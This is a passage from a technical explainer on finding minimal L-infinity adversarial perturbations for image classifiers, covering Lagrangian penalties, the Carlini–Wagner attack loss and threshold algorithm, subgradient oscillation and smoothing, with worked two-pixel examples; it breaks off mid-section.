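# Minimising L-infinity adversarial perturbations with Lagrangian methods

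## What is the smallest L-infinity perturbation, and how is it searched for?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The altered image normally looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding such an alteration for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Researchers now use these alterations to measure robustness. The smaller the change needed to fool a classifier, the less robust it is at that input.

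Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest amount by which it changes any single colour value in the image. Finding the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is a constrained optimisation problem, and plain gradient descent works poorly on it. Lagrangian methods turn the constraints into terms of the objective, each with a weight that determines how heavily a violation is penalised.

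The attacks discussed here assume white-box access: the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute the gradient of any output with respect to any pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), whose formulation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* is the starting point for most later work, call this assumption conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can often train a substitute, attack it, and use the result against the original model. The most important outputs are the logits, the raw scores for each class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

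### Two ways to measure a change

A network receives an image as a long vector x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The perturbation δ is the vector that the attacker adds to x, and δ_i is its i-th coordinate. The two norms that matter here are

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ_1² + … + δ_n²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ_1|, …, |δ_n|).

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so it combines the changes across the whole image. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate, regardless of how many coordinates change.

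The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. Inception v3, an image classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which makes 268,203 coordinates. Shifting every coordinate by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 2.03. Changing a single coordinate from 0 to 1 gives a value of 1 in both norms. The single change is therefore smaller by the L2 norm but 255 times larger by the L-infinity norm. The faint shift is also a realistic attack, since Carlini and Wagner report that they could make Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

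Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the usual argument for the L-infinity norm on images. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every coordinate changes by less than that. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance perfectly matches human perception. The precision argument also covers only changes smaller than 1/255, so it does not justify treating a change of 8/255 in every coordinate, a common test setting, as equivalent to no change.

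### Minimum norm and fixed budget

Write C(x) for the class that the network assigns to x, and k for the class that the attacker wants. The minimum-norm problem is

minimise ‖δ‖∞  subject to  C(x + δ) = k  and  x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is a targeted attack; an untargeted one asks only that C(x + δ) differ from the correct class. The fixed-budget problem swaps the objective and the constraint. It takes a size ε as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

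minimise f(x + δ)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε  and  x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ,

where f, the attack loss, is a function that falls as the network moves towards the wrong answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates gradient steps with a return to the allowed set, is the standard method for this second problem. The literature has several names for the pair. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write "min-radius" and "max-loss", while Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, write "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget".

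Solving the minimum-norm problem also solves the fixed-budget problem for every ε, because an attack within ε exists exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, therefore call the minimum-norm problem more general, and they also call it harder. Liang and colleagues prefer it for evaluation because it gives a separate robustness radius for each image, while the fixed-budget problem shows only whether an attack exists at one preset size.

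The radius an attack reports is only an upper bound on the minimum. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the exact problem is non-convex and NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and exact solvers take too much computation to run on large, normally trained networks. The same paper reports that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

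### A two-pixel example

One case is small enough to solve by hand. Take an image with two coordinates and a linear classifier, and suppose that the attack succeeds when

w·δ ≥ m,  with w = (1, 0.9) and m = 0.95.

The weights in w give the classifier's sensitivity to each coordinate, and m is the margin the attacker has to overcome. This setup leaves out the pixel limits for now.

If no coordinate may move by more than r, the attacker can gain at most r from the first coordinate and 0.9r from the second, or 1.9r in total. Reaching 0.95 requires r = 0.5, so the smallest L-infinity perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), with norm 0.5. Any other perturbation of that size leaves one coordinate short of its limit and misses the boundary. A fixed-budget attack on the same classifier succeeds exactly when ε is at least 0.5.

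The L2 problem has a different answer. The shortest vector that reaches the line w·δ = m points along w itself:

δ = (m / ‖w‖₂²) w = (0.95 / 1.81) × (1, 0.9) ≈ (0.525, 0.472).

The L2 solution has a Euclidean length of about 0.706, slightly less than the 0.707 of the L-infinity solution, (0.5, 0.5). Its largest coordinate is 0.525, which is 5% worse than the L-infinity optimum. The L2 solution changes the more sensitive coordinate more, whereas the L-infinity solution changes both equally, because raising the smaller coordinate to match the larger does not increase the L-infinity norm.

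The same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions. Write ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights. Hölder's inequality states that w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖δ‖∞, so a successful perturbation must have ‖δ‖∞ ≥ m/‖w‖₁. The perturbation

δ_i = (m / ‖w‖₁) sign(w_i)

attains that bound. Every coordinate moves by the same amount, in the direction of the sign of its weight. (A coordinate whose weight is zero may stay where it is.) Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack on these closed forms. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the optimal step for that approximation, and repeats until the answer changes. They state plainly that the procedure is greedy and carries no guarantee of reaching the minimum.

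The formula also shows why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. With n coordinates of average absolute weight a, the smallest perturbation is m/(an), which shrinks as n grows if a and m stay fixed. This effect is central to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, in which many changes, each too small to notice, add up to one large change in the output.

Pixel limits can prevent coordinates from taking equal steps. Suppose the two coordinates start at 0.7 and 0.2. The first can rise by only 0.3 before it reaches 1, so the second must move by 0.65/0.9 ≈ 0.722 to supply the remaining 0.65 of the required change. This raises the smallest L-infinity norm from 0.5 to about 0.722. In general, coordinates that reach their limit stop there, and the others all take the same larger step.

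### The attack loss

For a real network, the condition C(x + δ) = k is useless to gradient descent, because the class label is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner replace it with an attack loss f that is zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds. They compared seven candidates. The one they settled on uses the logits Z:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠k} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_k , 0 ).

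The function f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero if that difference is negative. Once the target's logit is the largest, f stays at zero, so a more confident misclassification does not reduce it further. In the two-pixel example, the corresponding function is f = max(0.95 − δ_1 − 0.9δ_2, 0).

The choice of loss made a large difference in their experiments, which used the L2 norm on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The best and worst losses differed by a factor of three in quality, and cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended, performed worst. Logits also worked better than softmax probabilities. With randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, the logit version succeeded on every image, while the same formula with softmax probabilities succeeded on between 44% and 74%, depending on how the attack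 enforced the pixel limits.

With f in hand, the constraint on the class can move into the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ + c·f(x + δ)  subject to  x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

The constant c > 0 is the penalty weight. It sets how much a unit of attack loss counts relative to a unit of perturbation size.

Only the pixel limits now remain as a constraint. Clipping each coordinate back into [0,1] after every step is the obvious remedy, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, since the input changes behind the optimiser's back. Clipping inside f instead creates flat spots: a coordinate that has drifted far past 1 has zero gradient, so descent cannot tell that bringing it back would help. Carlini and Wagner's third option is a change of variables. They introduce an unrestricted variable u_i for each coordinate and set

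δ_i = ½(tanh(u_i) + 1) − x_i.

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x_i + δ_i always lies between 0 and 1 and any unconstrained optimiser will work. They used Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size to each coordinate. The main advantage of the tanh substitution was convenience rather than quality. For the chosen loss, again with random targets, it gave an average L2 distortion of 3.47, compared with 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside f.

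### How large should the penalty weight be?

Someone picks a penalty weight before the optimisation starts, and picks again if the result is poor, whereas a Lagrange multiplier λ is an unknown of the constrained problem. Its value at the solution is the rate at which the smallest achievable norm rises as the constraint tightens. In the two-pixel example the smallest norm is m/1.9, so λ = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526, and raising the margin m from 0.95 to 1.05 raises the smallest norm from 0.5 to about 0.553. Methods that treat λ as a multiplier update it during the run, as Rony and colleagues do, raising it while the attack fails and lowering it once the attack succeeds.

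The two quantities are closely related, because c does not have to equal λ. It only has to exceed it. Restrict attention to perturbations (r, r), which are the best choice at each size r. Up to r = 0.5 the penalised objective is

r + c(0.95 − 1.9r) = 0.95c + r(1 − 1.9c).

If c is below 0.526, the coefficient of r is positive, so the minimum is at r = 0, where there is no perturbation. If c is above 0.526, the objective decreases until r = 0.5, where f reaches zero, and increases after that. The minimiser is then exactly (0.5, 0.5), whether c is 0.6 or 600.

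This exactness comes from the kink in f where it meets zero. Squaring the attack loss removes both the kink and the exactness. The slope of f² vanishes as the perturbation nears the boundary, so the norm term always outweighs the squared loss slightly before the attack succeeds. The table gives the L-infinity norm of the minimiser in the two-pixel example under each penalty.

| Penalty weight c | Hinge penalty, c·f | Squared penalty, c·f² |
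|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 (fails) | 0.154 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.5 (succeeds) | 0.361 (fails) |
| 10 | 0.5 (succeeds) | 0.486 (fails) |
| 100 | 0.5 (succeeds) | 0.499 (fails) |

Zhou and Lange (2012), in *Path Following in the Exact Penalty Method of Convex Programming*, state the general result. For a convex problem with a point that strictly satisfies the constraints, a hinge penalty returns the constrained solution at any finite weight above the largest multiplier. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, gives a proof for a single constraint. Let g be the attack loss before the cut-off at zero, S the smallest successful norm, and λ the multiplier. By convexity, ‖δ‖ + λg is never below S. At a failing perturbation g is positive, so for any penalty weight c > λ the penalised objective ‖δ‖ + cg is greater than ‖δ‖ + λg, and therefore greater than S. The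 smallest successful perturbation has zero penalty, so its objective equals S, and no failing perturbation can be the minimiser. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) observes that an exact penalty term of this kind must in general be non-smooth at the solution, so the kink is not specific to this example.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because they are not convex. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) covers the local case. If the penalty is exact at a constrained solution, there is a least weight above which that solution is a local minimum of the penalised objective. Descent may still settle in a different local minimum, including one where the attack fails. Liang and colleagues list as a caveat that penalty methods do not guarantee a result that satisfies the original constraint.

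Making c larger than necessary gives worse results in practice. Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below about 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew larger. They attribute this to the early steps of gradient descent becoming "overly-greedy", meaning that they reduce f as fast as possible regardless of the perturbation's size. A large c leaves the minimum where the theorem places it but makes it harder for gradient descent to reach.

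Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest weight c that works. In 70% of cases this came within 5% of the best result over all weights, and in 98% of cases within 30%. The search takes a lot of computation. When they compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over c with 10,000 Adam steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. The attacker also can't reuse one good value everywhere because, as Rony and colleagues point out, the best weight varies by orders of magnitude across images and models. The two-pixel example suggests why. There, c must exceed 1/‖w‖₁, the inverse of the classifier's total sensitivity, before descent changes the image, so a classifier whose output barely responds near the image needs a very large c. Carlini and Wagner saw an extreme case with a loss based on softmax probabilities, which are almost flat around a confidently classified image. That loss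 needed an average weight of about a million, which was then far too large near the boundary, where the gradient is steep.

A hand calculation shows the greedy effect in the two-pixel attack, starting at δ = 0 with a step size of 0.01. With c = 1, the penalty moves the perturbation to (0.01, 0.009) in the first step. With c = 100, it moves the perturbation to (1, 0.9), where the attack succeeds at twice the necessary norm. At that point f is zero and has no gradient, so only the norm term can shrink the perturbation.

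## Why is the L-infinity norm harder to minimise than the L2 norm?

The L-infinity norm is harder to minimise mostly because, almost everywhere, it depends on just one coordinate of the perturbation, while the L2 norm depends on all of them. If δ_1 is 0.5 and no other coordinate exceeds 0.45 in magnitude, a slight change to any of the others leaves the L-infinity norm at exactly 0.5. Gradient descent on the norm therefore lowers δ_1 and leaves the rest unchanged, including coordinates that are nearly as large.

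### Subgradients of the maximum

The L-infinity norm has a kink wherever two or more coordinates tie for the largest absolute value, and it has no gradient there. Subgradients fill the gap. A vector g is a subgradient of a convex function F at δ if

F(y) ≥ F(δ) + g·(y − δ)  for every y,

so that the flat surface through F(δ) with slope g never rises above the function. Where F is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient. At a kink there are many, and together they form the subdifferential. For the L-infinity norm at any δ other than zero, the subdifferential is

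∂‖δ‖∞ = conv{ sign(δ_k) e_k : |δ_k| = ‖δ‖∞ }.

Here e_k is the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and conv means the set of all weighted averages of the vectors in the braces. Liang and colleagues print the condition without the absolute value, which is wrong for negative coordinates. The formula holds because the norm is the maximum of 2n linear functions, δ_1, −δ_1, δ_2, −δ_2 and so on. The subgradients of such a maximum are the weighted averages of the gradients of the functions that attain it.

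Every subgradient is therefore zero on each coordinate whose absolute value is below the maximum, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. In the two-pixel example, the only subgradient at (0.5, 0.45) is (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.5), the subgradients are all the vectors (θ, 1 − θ) with θ between 0 and 1.

The squared L2 norm has the gradient 2δ, which is (1, 0.9) at δ = (0.5, 0.45). A descent step of size α on that norm alone multiplies every coordinate by 1 − 2α. Larger coordinates therefore lose more, and the steps get shorter as the perturbation shrinks. A subgradient of the L-infinity norm always has length 1 away from ties, however small the perturbation is.

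At the optimum, (0.5, 0.5), the subgradient of the norm that balances the attack loss is (0.526, 0.474), which is w multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier 0.526. An optimiser is unlikely to use this subgradient. *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions* (Asl and Overton, 2020) explains that practical code treats a maximum as if it were differentiable and breaks ties arbitrarily, so it returns the gradient of one function or the other. Here it would return (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neither shows that the search has reached the optimum.

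### Oscillation

Carlini and Wagner tried running gradient descent on c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞. They report "very poor results", without figures, and explain the failure with an example of two coordinates. Suppose δ_i is 0.5 and δ_j is slightly smaller. The norm penalises only δ_i, so it does not prevent descent from increasing δ_j. After one step δ_j may be larger, and the norm then penalises only δ_j. Descent can jump back and forth across the line δ_i = δ_j in this way while making almost no progress.

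In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, a paper on attacking speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner (2018) repeat the warning that optimisation under an L-infinity measure "will often oscillate around a solution without converging". They cite their earlier image paper for this, so it may not be a separate observation. Because of the oscillation, they changed their method to penalise the squared L2 norm while capping the largest change.

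The two-pixel example shows the same behaviour. Setting c = 0.6, which is above the multiplier of 0.526, puts the minimum of the penalised objective exactly at (0.5, 0.5). While the attack is failing, the penalty contributes −0.6 × (1, 0.9) = (−0.6, −0.54) to the gradient, and the norm adds 1 to the larger coordinate's entry. With a step size of 0.1, the perturbation changes by (−0.04, +0.054) when the first coordinate is larger and by (+0.06, −0.046) when the second is.

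The table compares this with descent on ‖δ‖₂² + c·f, with both runs starting from (0.5, 0.45) and using the same step size. The L2 problem has a multiplier of about 1.05, so it needs its own penalty weight, here 1.1. The attack succeeds once w·δ reaches 0.95.

| Step | L-infinity: δ | w·δ | L2: δ | w·δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.45) | 0.905 | (0.5, 0.45) | 0.905 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.504) | 0.914 | (0.510, 0.459) | 0.923 |
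| 2 | (0.52, 0.458) | 0.932 | (0.518, 0.466) | 0.938 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.512) | 0.941 | (0.524, 0.472) | 0.949 |
| 4 | (0.54, 0.466) | 0.959 | (0.530, 0.477) | 0.958 |

In the L-infinity run, the larger of the two coordinates becomes the smaller at every step. Each pair of steps moves the perturbation by a net (0.02, 0.008) only, so about 85% of the distance travelled cancels out. The first successful perturbation has a norm of 0.54, 8% above the optimum. In the L2 run, both coordinates rise together along a straight line, and the first successful perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.712, within 1% of the optimum.

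Both runs fall back after step 4, to (0.44, 0.466) and (0.424, 0.381), and neither succeeds again until step 13. This happens because the attack loss has a kink, beyond which only the norm term contributes to the gradient. The kink affects both the L2 and L-infinity problems, but only the L-infinity norm causes the zigzag.

The L-infinity norm is harder to minimise because its gradient jumps from one coordinate to the other when the search crosses the line where the two are equal in magnitude. The gradient still exists at every L-infinity iterate, since none is an exact tie.

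### Ties, sparse corrections and fixed steps

Three separate properties of the problem contribute to this behaviour, and they don't all have the same remedy.

One reason is that the search heads for a corner of the L-infinity norm, where the norm is not smooth. In the linear case, the optimal perturbation changes every coordinate with non-zero weight by the same magnitude, so all of these coordinates tie for the largest change. For an image, thousands of coordinates can be tied in this way. The L2 solution involves no such corner because the squared L2 norm is smooth everywhere.

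The second reason is that the norm term corrects only one coordinate at each step, unless several tie for the largest absolute value. A perturbation to a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the norm term shrinks only the largest. The others still move, because the attack loss usually has a non-zero gradient on all of them, but nothing limits their size.

If a linear classifier is equally sensitive to every coordinate and c is close to the multiplier, then in each step the penalty raises all 3,072 coordinates by 1/3,072 of the step size, and the norm lowers one coordinate by the whole step size. Lowering each coordinate once therefore takes 3,072 steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The coordinates stay spread over a range about as wide as the step size, so keeping them within 1/255 of each other requires a step size of about 1/255 or less.

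The third difficulty is the fixed step size, which can prevent convergence even in one dimension. Descent on |z| from z = 0.03 with step size 0.1 alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 forever, because the slope is 1 or −1 however close z is to zero. On z², the same step size gives 0.03, 0.024, 0.0192, and so on, converging to zero. Gradually shortening the steps would fix the oscillation on |z|, but the L-infinity subgradient would remain just as sparse.

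### Convergence with shrinking steps

Subgradient descent does converge on convex problems if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Write F for the penalised objective, δ* for its minimiser, g for the subgradient at δ and α for the step size. Expanding the squared distance to δ* after one step, and applying the definition of a subgradient, gives

‖δ − αg − δ*‖₂² ≤ ‖δ − δ*‖₂² − 2α(F(δ) − F(δ*)) + α²‖g‖₂².

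The middle term on the right is the progress and the last is the overshoot. The step is guaranteed to bring δ closer to the minimiser only when F(δ) − F(δ*) is greater than α‖g‖₂²/2. In the two-pixel run, that threshold is about 0.029 whenever the second coordinate is the larger one. At (0.46, 0.504), the objective is 0.026 above its minimum, which is below the threshold, and the next step increases the distance to the minimiser from 0.040 to 0.047.

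Reducing α lowers the threshold. Asl and Overton state the classical result that a convex objective that is bounded below converges to its minimum if the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. Steps of 0.1/k, where k is the iteration number, meet both conditions. From the same starting point, they bring the two-pixel attack to (0.497, 0.494) after ten steps, just short of success. The attack first succeeds at step 20, with a norm of 0.5025. This takes five times as many steps as the fixed-step run, but the error is about 16 times smaller.

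Asl and Overton add that convergence is often very slow in practice. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025) report in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* that, in the worst case, any method using only subgradients needs on the order of 1/ε² of them to come within ε of the minimum of a general convex function. Ten times the accuracy can therefore require a hundred times as many subgradients. Attacks on neural networks don't have even that guarantee, because the attack loss is not convex.

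Slow convergence matters less when each step takes little compute. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) seems to contradict the warnings about descent on the L-infinity norm. It splits the attack into alternating subproblems, one of which minimises ‖δ‖∞ plus a quadratic term that pulls δ towards a given vector. The paper uses the Adam optimiser for this subproblem and reports fast and robust convergence.

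That subproblem is much easier than the one Carlini and Wagner describe. The quadratic term gives each coordinate its own target, so most coordinates converge without relying on the norm. The subproblem also doesn't include the classifier, so an extra thousand steps take little computation, which the paper calls negligible compared with the subproblem that contains the network. The result is good evidence that descent can handle the norm in isolation, but little evidence about whether it can handle the norm and the attack loss together.

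### Line searches and quasi-Newton solvers

A line search chooses the step length by testing several lengths along the current direction and keeping one that lowers the objective enough. At a kink it may find no such length, which stops the optimisation. Suppose the two-pixel example starts again at (0.5, 0.45) with c = 0.6 and moves along the negative gradient to the lowest point in that direction. It reaches the tie at (0.479, 0.479), where w·δ is 0.910 and the attack still fails. The code returns the gradient for one coordinate or the other, and a step along the negative of either makes the other coordinate the largest and raises the objective. Increasing both coordinates equally would lower the objective, but neither gradient gives that direction.

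This happens in other problems too. *BFGS convergence to nonsmooth minimizers of convex functions* (2017) reports that steepest descent with a standard line search on u² + |v|, whose minimum is at (0, 0), often converges to a point where v is zero and u is not. Subgradient descent avoids this because it uses step sizes fixed in advance, so it keeps moving even when a step makes the objective worse.

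Quasi-Newton methods also estimate the curvature of the objective. The best known, BFGS, compares the gradients at successive points to approximate the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. The L-infinity norm is piecewise linear, so its true curvature is zero wherever it exists. BFGS nevertheless works on |z|, which is also piecewise linear, and Asl and Overton (2018) explain why in *Analysis of Limited-Memory BFGS on a Class of Nonsmooth Convex Functions*. The iterates jump from one side of zero to the other, so the slope changes by 2 every time, even as the steps get shorter. BFGS therefore estimates an ever larger curvature, as if the kink were a very sharp but smooth bend, and takes ever smaller steps.

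In experiments, full BFGS is very reliable on non-smooth functions, and it always reached the minimum of u² + |v|. However, *On the convergence of BFGS* (2017) notes that convergence for general non-smooth convex functions remains unproven.

The sparse subgradients of the L-infinity norm also make it harder for these solvers to estimate curvature. When the largest coordinate changes from i to j, the norm's gradient changes only in entries i and j. Each comparison of gradients therefore gives BFGS information about one pair of coordinates, but a tie among 3,072 coordinates has 3,071 independent directions. Until BFGS has information about all of them, its curvature estimate describes the few coordinates that have recently been largest and is wrong about the others.

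Liang and colleagues encountered this problem with PyGRANSO, a general solver for non-smooth constrained problems that combines BFGS with a standard treatment of constraints. They write that when few coordinates tie for the largest magnitude, each iteration may update only a handful of variables, and convergence can be slow. They tested this on the fixed-budget problem with ε = 0.03 and one CIFAR-10 image. The solver needed much less time and far fewer iterations after they replaced the norm with a separate limit on each coordinate and then combined those limits into a single constraint.

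*Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper, tested the two changes separately, again on a CIFAR-10 example. Each run had 600 seconds. The original form and the version with separate limits alone both ran out of time. Only the version that also combined the limits finished. Removing the sparse subgradients was not enough by itself because it left the solver with thousands of constraints.

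Full BFGS is also impractical for large images because it stores an n-by-n matrix, which for Inception v3 would have about 72 billion entries. Limited-memory BFGS (L-BFGS) stores only the last few gradient comparisons, but it works poorly on functions with kinks. Asl and Overton prove that its simplest form, with the usual scaling, can converge to a point that is not a minimum, even on a convex function with just one absolute-value term. In later experiments, they found that L-BFGS often broke down on non-smooth problems where full BFGS succeeded, although it frequently outperformed the subgradient method.

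### Smooth substitutes for the maximum

An obvious repair is to replace the L-infinity norm with a smooth function that is close to it. One candidate is the p-norm,

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p),

which equals the L2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. It always lies between ‖δ‖∞ and n^(1/p)‖δ‖∞. With 3,072 coordinates, the upper limit is 2.23 times the true norm at p = 10 and 1.08 times at p = 100. Guaranteeing an error below 1% takes a p of about 800.

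The minimiser can be much better than this bound suggests. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation in the p-norm makes |δ_i| proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)). In the two-pixel example, its largest coordinate is 0.525 at p = 2, 0.503 at p = 10 and 0.5003 at p = 100, against the optimum of 0.5. But the two weights in that example are nearly equal. A coordinate whose weight is 1% of the largest moves only 60% as far as the most sensitive coordinate at p = 10, and 95% as far at p = 100. It could move just as far without increasing the L-infinity norm, so part of the allowed change goes unused.

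*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) derives the same exponent for fixed-budget attacks in adversarial training, where a network learns from attacked images. It describes the effect as a filter that is close to 1 except where the gradient is near zero.

Raising p brings back the original problem, where one coordinate gets nearly all of the correction. The ratio of the gradient on coordinate i to the gradient on the largest coordinate is (|δ_i|/‖δ‖∞)^(p−1). At p = 100, a coordinate only 5% below the maximum receives 0.6% of the largest coordinate's gradient. Careless code also has rounding errors, since 0.03 to the power 30 already rounds to zero in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

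The other common substitute is the log-sum-exp function,

M_μ(δ) = μ log( Σ_i (e^(δ_i/μ) + e^(−δ_i/μ)) ),

where μ > 0 controls the amount of smoothing. The sum includes each coordinate with both signs because |δ_i| is the larger of δ_i and −δ_i. *Higher-Order Accelerated Methods for Faster Non-Smooth Optimization* (2019) gives the standard bound, which for these 2n terms is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ M_μ(δ) ≤ ‖δ‖∞ + μ log(2n).

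(Another version, in *Voltage stress minimization by optimal reactive power control* (2016), a paper on power grids, uses |δ_i|^(1+ε) with a small ε to smooth the absolute value instead of including both signs.)

Replacing the norm with log-sum-exp removes the zigzag in the two-pixel example. With μ = 0.1 and the same start, penalty weight and step size as before, the norm's contribution to the first gradient is about (0.62, 0.38) instead of (1, 0), so the penalty acts on both coordinates. The attack first succeeds at step 4 with δ = (0.510, 0.496), whose norm is 2% above the optimum, compared with 8% for direct descent.

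That value, μ = 0.1, would be useless on a real image. With 3,072 coordinates, the error bound is 0.87, while a typical perturbation has a norm of about 0.03. When every δ_i is much smaller than μ, the function is approximately a constant plus ‖δ‖₂²/(2nμ), so minimising it is nearly the same as minimising the L2 norm. Reducing the error bound to 0.001 requires μ ≈ 0.000115.

The smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change, may be as large as 1/μ, or about 8,700 here, so a step size that is safe everywhere is around 0.0001. The gradient also becomes sparse again. A coordinate 0.001 below the largest receives 1/6,144 of the largest coordinate's gradient.

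A better smooth function would not remove this trade-off. Samakhoana and Grimmer study functions whose smoothness constant is 1 when the L-infinity norm measures distance. Log-sum-exp over d terms overestimates the maximum by up to ln(d), and they prove that in high dimensions every smooth overestimate with this constant has an error of at least about 0.81 ln(d) somewhere. Ordinary gradient descent uses the L2 norm, for which they report better choices than log-sum-exp. The best possible error is then at most 1/4 in any dimension, compared with about 4.4 for log-sum-exp over 6,144 terms, shifted to centre its error. But under either norm, cutting the error by a factor of ten multiplies the smoothness constant by ten.

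Smoothing still helps in theory. For a maximum of smooth convex functions, Samakhoana and Grimmer show that smoothing followed by an accelerated gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε steps, while subgradient methods in general need 1/ε². Asl and Overton tested smoothing on eigenvalue problems and a difficult test function, not on attacks. They found that L-BFGS often did better on a smoothed problem than on the original, even when the smoothed problem was quite badly conditioned, meaning that its curvature differed greatly between directions. However, L-BFGS frequently failed when the smoothing was so slight that the function was in effect non-smooth.

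## How does the Carlini–Wagner attack penalise each coordinate separately?

Carlini and Wagner avoid the oscillation by taking the norm out of the objective. Their L-infinity attack sets a threshold τ, a limit that applies to every coordinate of the perturbation, and penalises each coordinate by the amount it exceeds that limit:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ_i (|δ_i| − τ)⁺  subject to  x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ,

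where (a)⁺ is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold stays fixed while the optimiser adjusts δ. If the result fools the classifier without exceeding τ, the attack lowers τ and optimises again.

The gradient of this penalty is sign(δ_i) for every coordinate whose magnitude exceeds the threshold τ, and zero for the rest. At (0.5, 0.45) with τ = 0.4, the gradient is (1, 1), whereas the gradient of the L-infinity norm is (1, 0). A gradient step on the penalty therefore shrinks all the coordinates above the threshold at once.

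In the two-pixel example, penalising each coordinate separately makes the attack succeed in fewer steps. We start again from (0.5, 0.45) with c = 0.6, but now use a step size of 0.01 and set τ = 0.51. The first coordinate soon reaches τ and moves back and forth across it, because the penalty has a kink there. The second coordinate stays below τ, so the penalty never reduces it. At step 10 the attack succeeds within the threshold, at (0.508, 0.493). Direct descent on the norm with the same settings first succeeds at step 37, with a norm of 0.502.

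The comparison is a little unfair to direct descent, which was not given 0.51 in advance as a good limit. The schedule for τ is used to find a good limit.

### The algorithm

The attack has two quantities to set, τ and c, and it adjusts them in nested loops.

1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very low value, and start from the original image.
2. Minimise the objective with Adam, using the tanh variables that keep every pixel within its range.
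3. If the attack fails, double c and return to step 2. Give up once c passes a preset cap.
4. If the attack succeeds and every |δ_i| is below τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and return to step 2, starting from the perturbation just found.
5. If the attack succeeds but some |δ_i| is not below τ, stop.

Carlini and Wagner describe the schedules for τ and c separately. For c, they refer back to their L0 attack, which minimises the number of changed pixels. The nesting above follows the code for that attack (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*), which starts c at 0.001, doubles it after every 1,000 Adam steps without success, and gives up when c reaches 2 million. If the attack never succeeds on an image, it tries 31 values of c and takes 31,000 steps.

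At τ = 1 the penalty is zero, since no pixel can change by more than 1, so the optimiser only reduces the attack loss until the classifier gives the wrong answer. The penalty becomes positive once τ drops below the largest pixel change in this first perturbation.

Starting each round from the last perturbation is called a warm start. A perturbation that met one threshold usually needs only small corrections to meet a threshold 10% lower, so later rounds are short. Carlini and Wagner report that with warm starts the attack is about as fast as their L2 attack run from a single starting point.

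The formula in their paper has (δ_i − τ)⁺, without the absolute value used above, and the stopping rule likewise compares δ_i with τ. Taken literally, the formula would not penalise negative changes. If the two-pixel classifier had weights (1, −0.9) and τ were 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, −0.944) would reach the margin of 0.95 with no penalty, although it darkens one pixel almost completely.

This is almost certainly a misprint. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) gives the same objective with |δ_i|, and the published code discussed below also takes absolute values.

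### Slack variables and their price

The threshold penalty is easier to analyse as a constrained problem. Give each coordinate a slack variable s_i, which measures how far it may exceed τ, and charge for the total:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ_i s_i  subject to  |δ_i| ≤ τ + s_i  and  s_i ≥ 0.

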